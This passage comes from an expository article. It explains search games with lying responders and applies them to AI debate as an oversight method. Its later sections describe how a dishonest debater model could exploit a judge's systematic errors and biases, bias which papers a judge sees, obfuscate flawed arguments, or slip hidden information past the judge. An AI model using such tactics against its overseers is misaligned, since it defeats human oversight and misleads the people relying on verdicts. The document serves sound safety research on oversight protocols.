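Comparisons are even less efficient than questions about single digits in a batch game. Only the comparison "is x below 8?" separates 7 from 8. If the Questioner asks it at most 2k times, the Responder can answer "yes" half the time and "no" the other half, then answer every other comparison truthfully, and both numbers remain possible. The Questioner therefore has to ask each of the M − 1 possible comparisons 2k + 1 times. For a million numbers, there are 999,999 cut-offs to ask about, compared with only 20 binary digits. In an adaptive game, the Questioner can first find out which cut-offs matter.

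The following table shows the largest search space the Questioner can handle if a tenth of the answers may be lies, in games of at least twenty questions:

| Permitted questions | Adaptive game | Batch game |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary sets | no limit | no limit |
| Comparisons | no limit | 6 |
| Single digits | 512 | 32 |

#### Comparisons with three answers

The Questioner can win despite more lies if each answer is more informative. *A Framework for Searching in Graphs in the Presence of Errors* (Dereniowski, Tiegel and colleagues, 2018) studies searches for a point in a network. The Questioner names a point, and the Responder either confirms that it is the target or names a neighbouring point on a shortest path to it. If the points form a line, this is a comparison with three possible answers: x is below the named number, equal to it or above it. The Questioner can then win for any lie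 fraction p below one half, even if the limit applies only to the total number of lies, in at most log M/(1 − H(p)) questions, where H is the entropy function from the previous section. For 1,024 objects, that is about 84 questions at p = 30% and 344 at p = 40%.

A case with three objects shows why the limit rises. Suppose the Questioner keeps asking whether x is below, equal to or above the middle one. Every answer fits exactly one object and counts against the other two, so n answers add 2n to the three tallies. At most n of these count against any one object, so at least n count against the other two. If p is below one half, those two tallies can't both stay within pn. With yes-or-no questions, the Responder can always give an answer that counts against only one of the three.

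#### Small sets

Limiting the size of the sets can greatly increase the number of extra questions needed to allow for each lie. *On the Rényi–Ulam Game with Restricted Size Queries* (Fraknói, Márton and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of finding one infected person with tests that can pool only a few samples. With 1,000 people and at most ten samples per test, its formula gives 103 tests if all results are correct, 203 if one may be wrong and 303 if two may be wrong. With no limit on pool size, ten tests would be enough if all results are correct and 14 if one may be wrong.

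A negative result counts against at most ten people. If k results may be wrong, clearing someone takes k + 1 negative results, so clearing nearly everyone takes about 100(k + 1) tests. The search is therefore impossible if 1% or more of the results may be wrong, because each additional hundred tests allows at least one more error.

### Errors that persist when a question is repeated

Many of these strategies rely on repeating questions, which is useless when a test is permanently broken. In Pelc's game without repeated questions, asking about the complement of an earlier set also counts as a repeat, because "is x outside A?" is just "is x in A?" with the answers reversed.

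With M objects and at most k lies, Pelc proved that this search is feasible exactly when

k < 2^(M − 3).

A question separates two objects, a and b, if it puts them on opposite sides. Each of the remaining M − 2 objects can go on either side, so 2^(M − 2) different questions separate a from b. If that number is at least 2k + 1, the Questioner can ask every possible question once and tell every pair apart, as with an ordinary code. If it is at most 2k, the Responder can answer half of these questions in favour of a and half in favour of b. Hearing the answers one at a time does not change whether the search is feasible.

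If no question may be repeated, the Questioner can't handle any lies with three objects, but can handle one lie with four, 127 with ten and 131,071 with twenty. More objects help because there are then more questions that separate any two of them. Pelc showed that with one lie and more than three objects, banning repeats doesn't increase the number of questions needed in the adaptive game. In the batch game with one lie, the ban raises the number from five to six for four objects, but makes no difference for larger powers of two. For example, Niven's 25 questions are already all different.

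This method needs a wide choice of questions. If the Questioner can ask only for single digits, one persistent error can permanently hide a digit. With only yes-or-no comparisons, one persistent error on "is x below 8?" makes 7 and 8 indistinguishable.

Disser and Kratsch (2017), in *Robust and adaptive search*, considered a case in which comparisons can still cope with persistent errors. Someone is looking for a file in a sorted register and may misread some of the labels. Each look at a file shows whether to search further left or further right, or that this is the right file. The directions may be wrong, but the searcher always recognises the right file on looking at it. For any c of at least 1, the search takes at most

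(1 + 1/c) log M + (2c + 2)k

looks, where k is the number of wrong directions. The same bound holds if k files give the wrong direction every time. With 2^20 files and five faulty ones, choosing c = 1 gives 60 looks. A faulty file misdirects only a searcher who looks at that file, so looks at other files can expose the mistake.

A searcher who can't recognise the right place may still be able to get close to it. In *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) studied comparisons that are wrong with a fixed probability below one half and give the same result every time. Suppose the searcher wants to insert an item into a sorted list of n items. Only one comparison separates two neighbouring positions, and repeating it can't reveal an error, so the exact position remains uncertain. But in time proportional to log n, the search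 can find a position that, with high probability, is off by at most a constant multiple of log n places. This also works if the list is slightly out of order.

### A short list instead of one answer

The Questioner may also accept a short list that is certain to contain the right object. In *Comparison-based search in the presence of errors*, Borgstrom and Kosaraju (1993) proved that such a list is possible for any lie fraction below one half, even if the limit applies only to the total number of lies. According to Pelc's survey, the length of the list doesn't depend on the size of the search space, and the number of comparisons is proportional to log M.

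At a lie fraction above one third, the Responder can keep two candidates in the game at the expense of a third candidate. Keeping many candidates is harder, because the Questioner can split them evenly. Suppose 40% of the answers may be lies, and the Questioner asks about every second candidate in the ranking, as in the strategies of Spencer and Winkler and of Aslam and Dhagat. Apart from an early stretch with many ties, every answer counts against at least nine of the twenty leading candidates. After n questions, the tallies of answers against these twenty add up to about 9n or more. If all twenty were still in the game, the total could be at most 20 × 0.4n = 8n. So fewer than twenty candidates remain in a long enough game.

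The same argument works for any lie fraction p below one half, but the list gets longer as p approaches one half. Majority votes finish the search when lies are prefix-bounded, but they may fail here because the Responder may still have enough lies left to make the majority answer false.

#### List decoding with feedback

Coding theorists call this list decoding, which Peter Elias and John Wozencraft introduced in the 1950s. The receiver of a noisy message produces a short list that must include the real message. List decoding with feedback is the adaptive game with a list as the final answer.

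Gupta and Zhang asked how many lies the Questioner can survive with a list of a given length. For a list of two, the exact threshold is 3/7, or about 43%, and the Questioner can reach it with Spencer and Winkler's strategy. For a list of length L, they proved that no strategy can survive a lie fraction above

(2^L − 1)/(2^(L+1) − 1)

in a large search space. The following table compares these limits with the known thresholds for batch games:

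| Length of the list | Adaptive game | Batch game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3/7 (42.9%) | 1/4 |
| 3 | at most 7/15 (46.7%) | 5/16 (31.3%) |
| 4 | at most 15/31 (48.4%) | 5/16 (31.3%) |

It is not known whether any strategy reaches 7/15 for a list of three. Spencer and Winkler's strategy does not, because Gupta and Zhang showed that the Responder can keep four candidates in the game against it with lies in about 31/67 of the answers, or 46.3%. They conjecture that with feedback, the gap between the threshold and one half shrinks exponentially as the list length L grows. In the batch game, the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√L.

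Letting the Questioner name a list of two objects doesn't raise the limit in the batch game. Suppose the n questions are random and the Responder always gives the answer that fits at least two of three chosen objects. With probability one quarter, the true answer is the same for all three, and the Responder's answer counts against none of them. Otherwise it counts against exactly one. The three objects therefore have about 3n/4 answers against them in total, or n/4 each, so all three survive if slightly more than a quarter of the answers may be lies. In the adaptive game, the Questioner can use earlier answers to choose questions that separate these three objects.

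Accepting a list of L candidates as the answer saves few questions. In the coin-tossing argument for the volume bound, the average number of survivors can then be L instead of 1, which lowers the required number of questions by only about log L/(1 − H(p)). *Efficient and rate-optimal list-decoding in the presence of minimal feedback* (2025) notes that 1 − H(p) remains an upper limit on the rate even with full feedback. The best possible rates for short lists are still poorly understood.

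### When only a "no" can be false

Lies do much less harm if the Responder can tell only half-lies, meaning that a "no" may be false but a "yes" is always true. Pelc gives the example of optical communication, where a detector may miss a photon but can't detect one that nobody sent. Deppe, Lebedev and colleagues (2020), in *Coding with Noiseless Feedback over the Z-channel*, proved that an adaptive Questioner can still succeed with any fraction of half-lies below 100%.

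For a small search space, the Questioner can number the objects from 0 to M − 1 and count the "yes" answers. If the count is c, the next question is "is x greater than c?". The count can never exceed x. A false "no" leaves the count unchanged and uses up one question. After M − 1 + k questions, where k is the maximum number of half-lies, the count equals x. With six objects, 50 questions are enough even if 45 of the answers are false.

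This would take too long for a million objects, so Deppe and colleagues begin with blocks of questions that have a fixed number of true "yes" answers, whichever object is right. The number of missing "yes" answers shows how many lies the Responder told in that block. With this method, the number of questions is proportional to log M. Doubling a large search space adds about 4 questions if a third of the answers may be false, 8 if half may be false, and 263 if 90% may be false.

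If the number of lies is fixed and the search space is large, handling each half-lie requires about one question fewer than handling an ordinary lie. The Questioner needs feedback to benefit fully from half-lies. In the batch game, the number of questions cannot stay proportional to log M once a quarter of the answers may be false.

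## How does a debate with a fallible judge resemble the game?

In AI debate, two models argue before a judge, who is a human or a weaker model. It is a method for getting reliable answers to questions that people can't check themselves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models that are more capable than their human supervisors. The judge can give false answers, as the Responder can in the Rényi–Ulam game, and one of the two debaters may benefit from them.

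### How a debate is decided

Both models see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge picks the winner. Training rewards each model for winning, and one model's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues hoped that honesty would be the best strategy because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they left this to be tested experimentally in each setting.

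In one example from "AI Safety via Debate", a judge asks where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument until one of them has no reply that could change the judge's mind, rather than listing everything that matters about the two places.

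Questions with an exact answer allow the same narrowing. Suppose the models debate how many primes are below 128. The correct number is 31, but Alice claims 32. Alice must then give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 32, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it the same way, and they continue until a single number is left. The judge checks the additions and decides whether that number is prime. This takes seven steps for 128 numbers and about twenty for a million, as in Ulam's game without lies.

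Later versions made this narrowing part of the rules. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments with human debaters in which the dishonest side often evaded awkward questions in free discussion. They therefore divided the debate into rounds, each about one disputed point from the round before, and the judge's view of the last round decided the whole debate. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) explain why one line of argument may be enough. If both debaters are good, they can foresee where each line would lead, so the result of one line is evidence of what the judge would have decided after hearing all of them, though the judge still has to get the final question right.

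### Who plays which part

The parts in a debate correspond roughly to those in the game:

| In the game | In a debate |
|---|---|
| The Questioner | the protocol: the rules for putting questions to the judge and turning the answers into a verdict |
| The Responder's answers | the judge's answers |
| The adversary who places the lies | a dishonest debater |
| The unknown object | the correct answer to the question under debate |
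| The limit on lies | an assumption about how often the judge is wrong |

The game is only an analogy for debate, and the adversary is where it fits least well. In the game, the Responder hears a question and then decides whether to lie. A judge isn't trying to deceive anyone, and may have the same misconceptions whatever the debaters do. A dishonest debater may be unable to create new errors, but can try to exploit an existing one by steering the debate to a question the judge already gets wrong.

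The prime-number debate shows how this can work. The number 91 looks prime but is 7 × 13. Suppose the judge believes that 91 is prime and is right about every other number below 128. Alice claims one prime too many and, at each split, assigns the extra prime to the half that contains 91:

| Range in dispute | Primes in the range | Alice's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0–127 | 31 | 32 |
| 64–127 | 13 | 14 |
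| 64–95 | 6 | 7 |
| 80–95 | 2 | 3 |
| 88–95 | 1 | 2 |
| 88–91 | 1 | 2 |
| 90–91 | 0 | 1 |
| 91 | 0 | 1 |

Bob has to pick the half where Alice's figure is wrong, because in the other half Alice is right and would win. Each correct choice brings the debate closer to 91. When it gets there, the judge declares 91 prime, and Alice wins. Bob chose the half at every step, but Alice determined where his choices led by choosing where to put the false figure. This single error by the judge is enough for Alice to win, even though the judge is wrong about fewer than 1% of the numbers. It would still be enough if the range contained a million numbers and the judge were wrong about only one.

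If the rules allowed another statement, Bob could still win by pointing out that 91 is 7 × 13, which the judge could check. Irving and colleagues meant debates to continue until they reach a statement the judge can assess correctly, even if the judge felt certain earlier. A misconception therefore decides the debate only if nothing Bob can say before the limit corrects it.

### A majority of 99 claims

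A verdict is safer if it depends on many of the judge's answers. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI system that does social science research and has to defend a modelling assumption. The assumption counts as justified if most of the relevant published papers are correct and support it. With 99 papers, the debate involves 99 smaller claims, and at least 50 must hold. Li and colleagues were studying false claims by a debater, but their example also shows how much damage a judge's errors can do.

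Suppose that 66 of the 99 papers really are in favour, and that the judge assesses all 99, with a 20% chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the others. On average, the judge misses about 13 of the 66 favourable papers and wrongly counts about 7 of the other 33 as favourable. That leaves about 59 in favour, and the verdict is right about 99% of the time. If a dishonest debater can choose which papers the judge gets wrong, 17 errors, fewer than the 20 or so expected in the random case, are enough to reverse the verdict, because all of them can fall on favourable papers and reduce the count to 49.

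The gap depends on how clear the true majority is:

| Papers truly in favour, out of 99 | Chance of a correct verdict with 20% random errors | Targeted errors needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53% | 1 |
| 58 | 90% | 9 |
| 66 | 99% | 17 |
| 99 | almost 100% | 50 |

The last row is the game with two candidates, where the Questioner repeats one question 99 times and can survive 49 lies. In the other rows, some of the true answers already support the wrong conclusion, so the opponent needs fewer false ones.

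More papers help only against random errors. If the judge has a 40% chance of misjudging each paper, the verdict on 99 papers with 66 in favour is right about 75% of the time. With 999 papers and 666 in favour, this rises to 98%. In both cases, targeted errors on about one sixth of the papers reverse the verdict.

#### How fixed errors become targeted ones

A debater who can't influence the judge's opinion of any paper may still be able to choose the papers. Suppose there are 300 relevant papers, 200 of them in favour, and the judge misreads one fifth of each group, so that 40 favourable papers are counted as unfavourable. A dishonest debater who selects 66 favourable papers and 33 unfavourable ones can include 17 of those 40 and leave out every unfavourable paper that the judge misreads. The selection has the same proportions as the full literature and contains no false statement, but the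 judge counts only 49 of the 99 papers as favourable. The debater has achieved the same result as a Responder who lies 17 times, without changing any of the judge's answers.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, define a property that protects against such placement. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when anyone changes up to a fraction ε of the answers it relies on. With 66 favourable papers out of 99, the majority survives any 16 changes. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the answers come from people. Human judgment is error-prone, and an output that depends on every answer being right would not mean much.

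### A verdict that rests on one claim

When the debate narrows to one final claim, the majority no longer protects the verdict. Suppose the judge is wrong about 20% of claims. If the debaters' choices didn't affect which claim came last, the verdict would be right 80% of the time. But suppose a dishonest debater can choose between ten lines of argument that end in different claims, and the judge's errors on these claims are independent. The chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them is then 89%, and with twenty lines it is 99%. A judge who is wrong about only 1% of claims is just as vulnerable if the debater has 500 lines to choose from.

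These figures assume that the dishonest debater fully controls where the debate goes. The rules may not allow that, and the honest debater will try to prevent it. Barnes and colleagues had no settled way to choose which disputed objection to debate next, so to be cautious they let the dishonest debater choose. If the honest debater wins even under that rule, the method doesn't depend on the honest debater controlling where the debate goes.

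A verdict can also be fragile when the judge assesses many claims. If a conclusion requires all 99 claims to be true, one error is enough to reject it. Random errors are then nearly as harmful as targeted ones, because a judge who is wrong 1% of the time would get all 99 right only about 37% of the time. The number of judged claims therefore matters less than how many answers would have to change to change the verdict.

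### Natural and induced distributions

Debaters train on many debates and learn from who wins, so Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to average out. A lie that wins by luck will usually lose the next time, so the debaters don't learn to rely on it. But if the judge makes the same mistake every time, the same lie keeps winning. Buhl and colleagues therefore worry only about systematic errors, such as those caused by claims that play on the judge's biases or emotions. In a list of research problems, Anthropic compares a model in this position to a student taking tests written by a less intelligent teacher. The student can learn which wrong answers the teacher will mark as right. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do research, optimisation leaves mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

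A judge's overall error rate may therefore be a poor guide to how reliable the verdicts are. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, distinguishes two distributions of questions. The natural distribution could be the questions that people normally receive. The induced distribution consists of the questions that reach the judge at the end of a debate, once the debaters have learned to play well. Training may push the debaters towards strange questions that hardly ever occur naturally, and most of these could be among the small share that people get wrong.

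In the prime-number example, if the natural distribution makes every number below 128 equally likely, the judge is wrong 0.8% of the time. But if Alice has learned to exploit the misconception, every debate where Alice lies ends with 91, and the judge is wrong in all of them. Irving and colleagues had already seen a milder shift in an experiment with images of handwritten digits. A judge shown random pixels made scattered errors, while successful lies in debate clustered on the digits 8 and 9.

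Developers can learn the induced distribution from the questions trained debaters ask. They may not know the natural distribution, because nobody has a complete record of the questions people normally face. But it is easier to believe that people are usually right about familiar questions than about whatever the debaters come up with. In either case, as Irving points out, a low error rate is an assumption about the judge.

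### Letting one debater overrule the judge

Irving starts from a common model of debate in complexity theory. The model includes an ideal procedure that would consult the judge about every branch of the argument. This procedure would take far too long to run, and debate is a shortcut to the same result. Proofs about such debates assume that the ideal procedure gives a safe answer even with the judge's actual errors. Irving considers this a strong assumption, because the procedure would itself have to work around every question that people systematically get wrong.

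He therefore proposes the weaker assumption that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. Nobody needs to know which questions the judge gets wrong. This assumption resembles the game's limit on lies.

In the debate, Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. The proposal then lets Bob mark a set of questions for rejection, provided that a question drawn from μ falls in this set with probability at most ε. Whenever the debate puts one of these questions to the judge, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any other. This gives Bob much the same power as the Responder in the game, since he can place false answers wherever they harm Alice most. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, Alice can win if and only if there is an argument that survives errors on a fraction ε of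 the questions.

In the example of the majority of 99 papers, suppose μ gives each question the same probability and ε is just large enough to allow eight errors. If only 49 papers are truly in favour, Alice's statement is false. The judge's errors could raise the count to 57, but the rule lets Bob reverse those eight answers and bring it back to 49, so Alice loses. Without the rule, a single error in Alice's favour would have produced a false verdict.

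The rule also makes it harder to defend a true statement. If 66 papers are in favour, the judge's errors may lower the count to 58, and Bob's rewrites can lower it by another eight, to 50. Alice still wins, but with nine errors and nine rewrites the count would fall to 48. So a true verdict that could survive 16 errors without the rule is only certain to survive eight with it. Similarly, codewords in an error-correcting code must differ in more than twice as many places as there are lies. In return, the rule prevents Alice from winning with a false statement, as long as the assumption about the judge is true.

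#### A copy of Bob as the list of rejected questions

Bob's set of rejected questions could be far too large to write down, so Irving suggests representing it with Cliff, a copy of Bob saved right after the debaters receive the debate's question. Cliff answers whether Bob rejects a given question and is then reset to the saved state, so that earlier questions can't influence later answers. Asking Cliff about random questions drawn from μ shows whether he rejects too many. The debate then proceeds, and Bob may change the judge's answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

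Cliff has to decide about questions before it is clear from the debate which ones matter, so Bob may have to think through a great deal in advance. Irving considered building up Cliff gradually as the debate narrows, but did not see how, because different branches of the argument can lead to the same questions. It is also less clear what the rule achieves when the debaters have limited computing power, since Bob can then reject only sets of questions that are simple enough to describe.

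*Computational Complexity Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes a related open problem. The problem is to find a version of debate in which one side can block questions that exploit systematic human bias.

### Can anyone measure ε, and do narrow questions survive?

Wei Dai raised two objections in a comment on Irving's post. One concerns ε, the judge's error rate. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the questions a judge would face have no known correct answer to compare with the judge's. Dai did not see how an experiment could establish ε for those questions.

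In reply, Irving offered two ways to choose ε. One is to compare the judge's answers with more accurate ones, which people can sometimes get by using more resources, for example by giving a team of experts more time. If μ is known, this comparison gives some idea of the error rate. The other is to raise ε until the debates stop making progress on their intended task, and then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this "isn't amazing", because it chooses ε for usefulness rather than safety.

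Neither way fully answers the objection. A team of experts can reveal only errors the team doesn't share, and UK AISI notes that human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time. Adjusting ε until debates remain useful shows how much error the method can tolerate, but the judge may make more errors than that.

Dai's other objection is that the rule may make it impossible to defend true answers to narrow questions. As an analogy, Dai imagined a judge that always knows whether a computer program will stop or run forever, a problem that no algorithm can solve for all programs. The debate is about one program, and μ gives every program the same probability. The programs relevant to this one are a tiny share of all programs, so Bob can reject every question about them. Alice can then win only by proving the answer without the judge, even though the judge is never wrong. Dai was unsure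 how far the analogy applies to human judges.

The 99 papers run into the same difficulty if μ covers more than the papers, because even a very small ε can then cover a whole subject. Suppose μ gives equal probability to a million questions from many fields, and ε is only 0.1%. Bob can then reject 1,000 questions, including all 99 about the papers, so taking a majority among those 99 doesn't help Alice. The calculation with eight errors worked because μ contained only the questions about the papers.

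Dai also asked whether Bob chooses the rejected questions after seeing the question under debate. In the version with Cliff, he does, because the debate starts with the question and the copy comes next. Irving's reply covered the choice of ε but not narrow questions, so the objection remains unanswered, though it concerns the rule's usefulness more than its safety. Alice's defeat would mean only that the statement isn't secure against the judge's possible errors, and the statement could still be true.

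In another comment on the post, Roger Dearnaley argued that a single error rate describes human judges too crudely. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed, stressed or being manipulated, and they differ in skill. Some of these causes produce mostly random errors, while manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction, and a limit like ε doesn't distinguish between them. The rule guards against the worst placement of errors, so it may reject many arguments that would survive the errors people actually make.

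### Which results carry over

Errors count in a debate the same way they do in the game. A false verdict, like a candidate in the game, remains possible as long as the judge could reach it without exceeding the assumed limit on errors. The difference between random and adversarial errors also applies to debate, as the majority of 99 papers shows.

The thresholds of one half, one third and one quarter do not carry over to debate. They hold for a Questioner who can ask about any subset of a large search space, and they limit the fraction of false answers within a single game. In Irving's assumption, ε is a fraction of all the questions that might come up. A debate may put only one of these to the judge, and if the judge gets it wrong, the error rate in that debate is 100%. A judge who is wrong about 10% of questions may therefore still be unsafe, even though 10% is less than one third. As with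 the 99 papers, the tolerable number of errors depends on the argument.

A debate on a yes-or-no question has only two possible results, and with two candidates the Questioner can find the right one even if nearly half of the answers are lies. But that strategy asks the same decisive question repeatedly, and a judge who could answer that question wouldn't need a debate. Repetition is also less effective with a judge, because a judge with a fixed misconception gives the same wrong answer every time.

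Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question or taking the majority answer of several people. This helps if the errors differ between wordings or between people, but not if everyone shares a bias. The same limitation applies to a protocol restated in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which averages many independent answers from a judge whose answers vary at random.

The honest debater has no counterpart in the game. The Questioner doesn't know the object and can't talk the Responder out of a lie, whereas an honest debater may know the truth and can explain to the judge why 91 is not prime. A dishonest debater can also influence the judge's answers, and in that respect is closer to the Responder than a debater who only exploits the judge's existing errors. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes an experiment in which presenting one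 side's arguments in ways meant to trigger biases moved human judgments towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average.

A judge whose errors are fixed resembles a Responder who commits to a pattern of lies before the game begins. This gives the protocol an advantage that the Questioner normally lacks, which it can use by asking unpredictable questions. In the example with 300 papers, the dishonest debater won by choosing which 99 the judge would see. If the protocol instead draws the 99 at random, the judge will consider about 59 of them favourable on average, and the verdict is again right about 99% of the time. This works only because the list of papers exists before the debate. If the debaters write the claims themselves, a dishonest debater can fill the list with claims that the judge gets wrong, and choosing among them at random does not help.

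## What do debate protocols prove about a judge who can err?

Computer scientists have proved several theorems about who wins a debate. In most of them, the judge is an oracle, a black box that returns an answer to any question. Debate is then a shortcut to the result of the ideal procedure described in the previous section. A theorem of this kind can guarantee that a lying debater loses, but it covers the judge's mistakes only if it allows for an oracle that can err.

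### A reliable judge with corrupted advice

An early model comes from cryptography in 1988, thirty years before AI debate. *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990) studies a verifier with little computing time who consults an honest adviser with unlimited computing power. An adversary controls the line between them and can alter or block most messages, but a small share arrives intact. The verifier doesn't know which messages are genuine. If one answer in a hundred gets through on average, asking the same question 500 times produces at least one honest answer 99.3% of the time, along with hundreds of false ones.

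In an equivalent version, the verifier consults several advisers, at least one of whom is honest. Feige and colleagues compare this to a court where two lawyers know every detail of a case and the judge has little time. Suppose the question is who wins a board game from a given position if both sides play perfectly. If one adviser says White and the other says Black, the verifier has each play the side they named. The honest adviser has the winning side and plays perfectly, and so wins. With more advisers, the verifier has two who disagree play each other, dismisses the loser and repeats this until the remaining advisers agree.

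The verifier can settle any problem in PSPACE this way, meaning any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes an enormous amount of time. Feige and colleagues showed that this works even when the verifier can't tell which adviser sent which message. If the adversary also sees each honest message before choosing its own, the verifier can't settle anything outside PSPACE. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved in 2018 that debate between debaters with unlimited computing power can settle the same class of problems.

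In the Rényi–Ulam game, the Questioner can't win if half the answers may be lies, even with only two candidates. Feige and colleagues' verifier can win when 99% of the answers are false, because the verifier knows the rules of the board game and can see who has won. All the false answers are in the advice, and the verifier's own judgment is never wrong. A verifier who misjudged certain final positions would be like the judge who believes 91 is prime, since a dishonest adviser could try to steer the game to one of those positions.

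### How little a reliable judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) also assumes a judge who makes no mistakes, and measures how much of a debate the judge has to read. This measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits the judge can read and still always reach the correct verdict. The bits can come from the debaters' statements and from the input, which is the data the question is about.

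A technique called cross-examination means the judge needs to read very little. Suppose the disputed result comes from a computation with 2^20 steps (about a million), each of which combines two earlier bits into a new one. Alice writes down the result of every step. If her final result is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob points to one such step. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes 20 bits, and then the three bits Alice gave for that step and its two inputs. The total is 23 bits, or log s + 3 for a computation with s steps.

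If the result depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge must read at least log n bits. A judge who chooses at random what to read, and accepts an error rate of one third, must still read at least log n − 3. For every problem in PSPACE, reading a number of bits proportional to log n is enough. For a million-bit input, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number at around 20.

These results don't cover a judge who misreads something, but the technique behind them shows how much damage a misreading could do. Suppose Alice's whole computation is correct. Bob can point to any step, and if the judge misreads one of its three bits, Alice may seem to have made a mistake. Bob can therefore win if there is just one step out of a million that the judge is bound to misread. An honest Bob is just as vulnerable, because one misread bit in his pointer sends the judge to a different step, where Alice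 may have made no mistake.

Random misreadings are easier to deal with. If the judge misreads each bit 1% of the time, it reads all 23 correctly only 79% of the time. Reading each bit five times and taking the majority raises this to more than 99.9%, if the misreadings are independent. But repetition doesn't remove errors the judge makes on every reading, and when a verdict depends on few answers, there are few correct answers to outvote the wrong ones.

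### A judge whose answers vary at random

An earlier protocol, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), allows some variation in the judge's answers. It assumes that each question has a fixed probability of a "yes" and that every answer is an independent draw, even when a question is repeated, as if a new, randomly chosen person answered each time. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because an honest debater needs little more computing than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge needs much less.

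Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The agreed plan excludes studies with clear methodological flaws, and deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgment. Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step. For each question of judgment, she also predicts how likely a person is to say yes. Suppose she excludes a study and predicts that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob thinks the prediction is wrong, he stops the debate, and many people answer the question. Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%. Otherwise, Bob wins.

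If Bob doesn't object, a random draw with Alice's stated probability settles the question, and the debate moves on. Both debaters contribute a random number to the draw, so neither can bias it alone.

#### The Lipschitz condition

Alice could make many predictions that are each slightly wrong. The judge might not be able to detect any one of these errors, but together they could change the result. The theorem therefore requires a Lipschitz condition. Under this condition, changing the probability of a "yes" by at most δ on every question changes the probability of the final result by at most Kδ, for some fixed number K.

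Arguments that look alike can have very different values of K. In the previous section's example of a majority of 99 papers, suppose the judge always gives the same answer when asked about the same paper. If 66 papers are in favour, K is about 3. If 50 are in favour, K is 50, because changing the answer on any one of those 50 papers can reverse the majority.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest debater wins with a probability of at least 60%. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can raise this as close to certainty as desired. The number of answers the judge must give is proportional to K², however many steps the plan has. K is squared because Alice's predictions must be accurate to within a margin proportional to 1/K and, as in any poll, halving the margin of error takes four times as many answers. A majority of 50 out of 99 therefore needs about 300 times as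 many answers as a majority of 66. The constants in the proof are also very large. Even when K is 1, the disputed question needs roughly 20 million answers, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the number of answers grows than for planning a real debate.

#### Polling doesn't correct a bias

The theorem assumes that the plan would give the correct result more than two thirds of the time if someone carried it out in full with the judge's actual answers. If 75% of people see a flaw in a sound study, asking more people only gives a more precise estimate of that 75%. The protocol stops Alice from misreporting what people think, but it doesn't check whether they are right. The theorem therefore covers independent random errors, and only if the plan still meets that assumption despite them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when the judge may be wrong on an arbitrary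 but limited set of questions, which would be the counterpart of adversarial lies.

The margin for polling error also lets Alice shift a prediction by less than the judge can detect and still win. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that a debater can use such small shifts to convey information about an unrelated question, and that the amount conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This can happen even when the verdict is correct.

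### A guarantee on average

In the doubly-efficient protocol, Alice has to write out the whole argument. Splitting a claim into sub-claims, then continuing with only one and splitting it in turn, takes less work, but it means a dishonest debater can hide a flaw where nobody can find it.

Suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these sub-claims is false, but he can't work out which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared in experiments with human debaters before anyone had a theory of it.

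In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Bob estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to pick a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten sub-claims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so hiding the flaw gains her little. The judge decides only the last sub-claim.

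An honest Alice needs a stable argument. A step in an argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being reversed when each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being reversed, even if the reversals tend to happen together. The first version of the paper, from 2025, defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected it. If an argument isn't stable, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest Alice still can't do well on average. Stability is therefore necessary for usefulness but not for safety, according to the paper.

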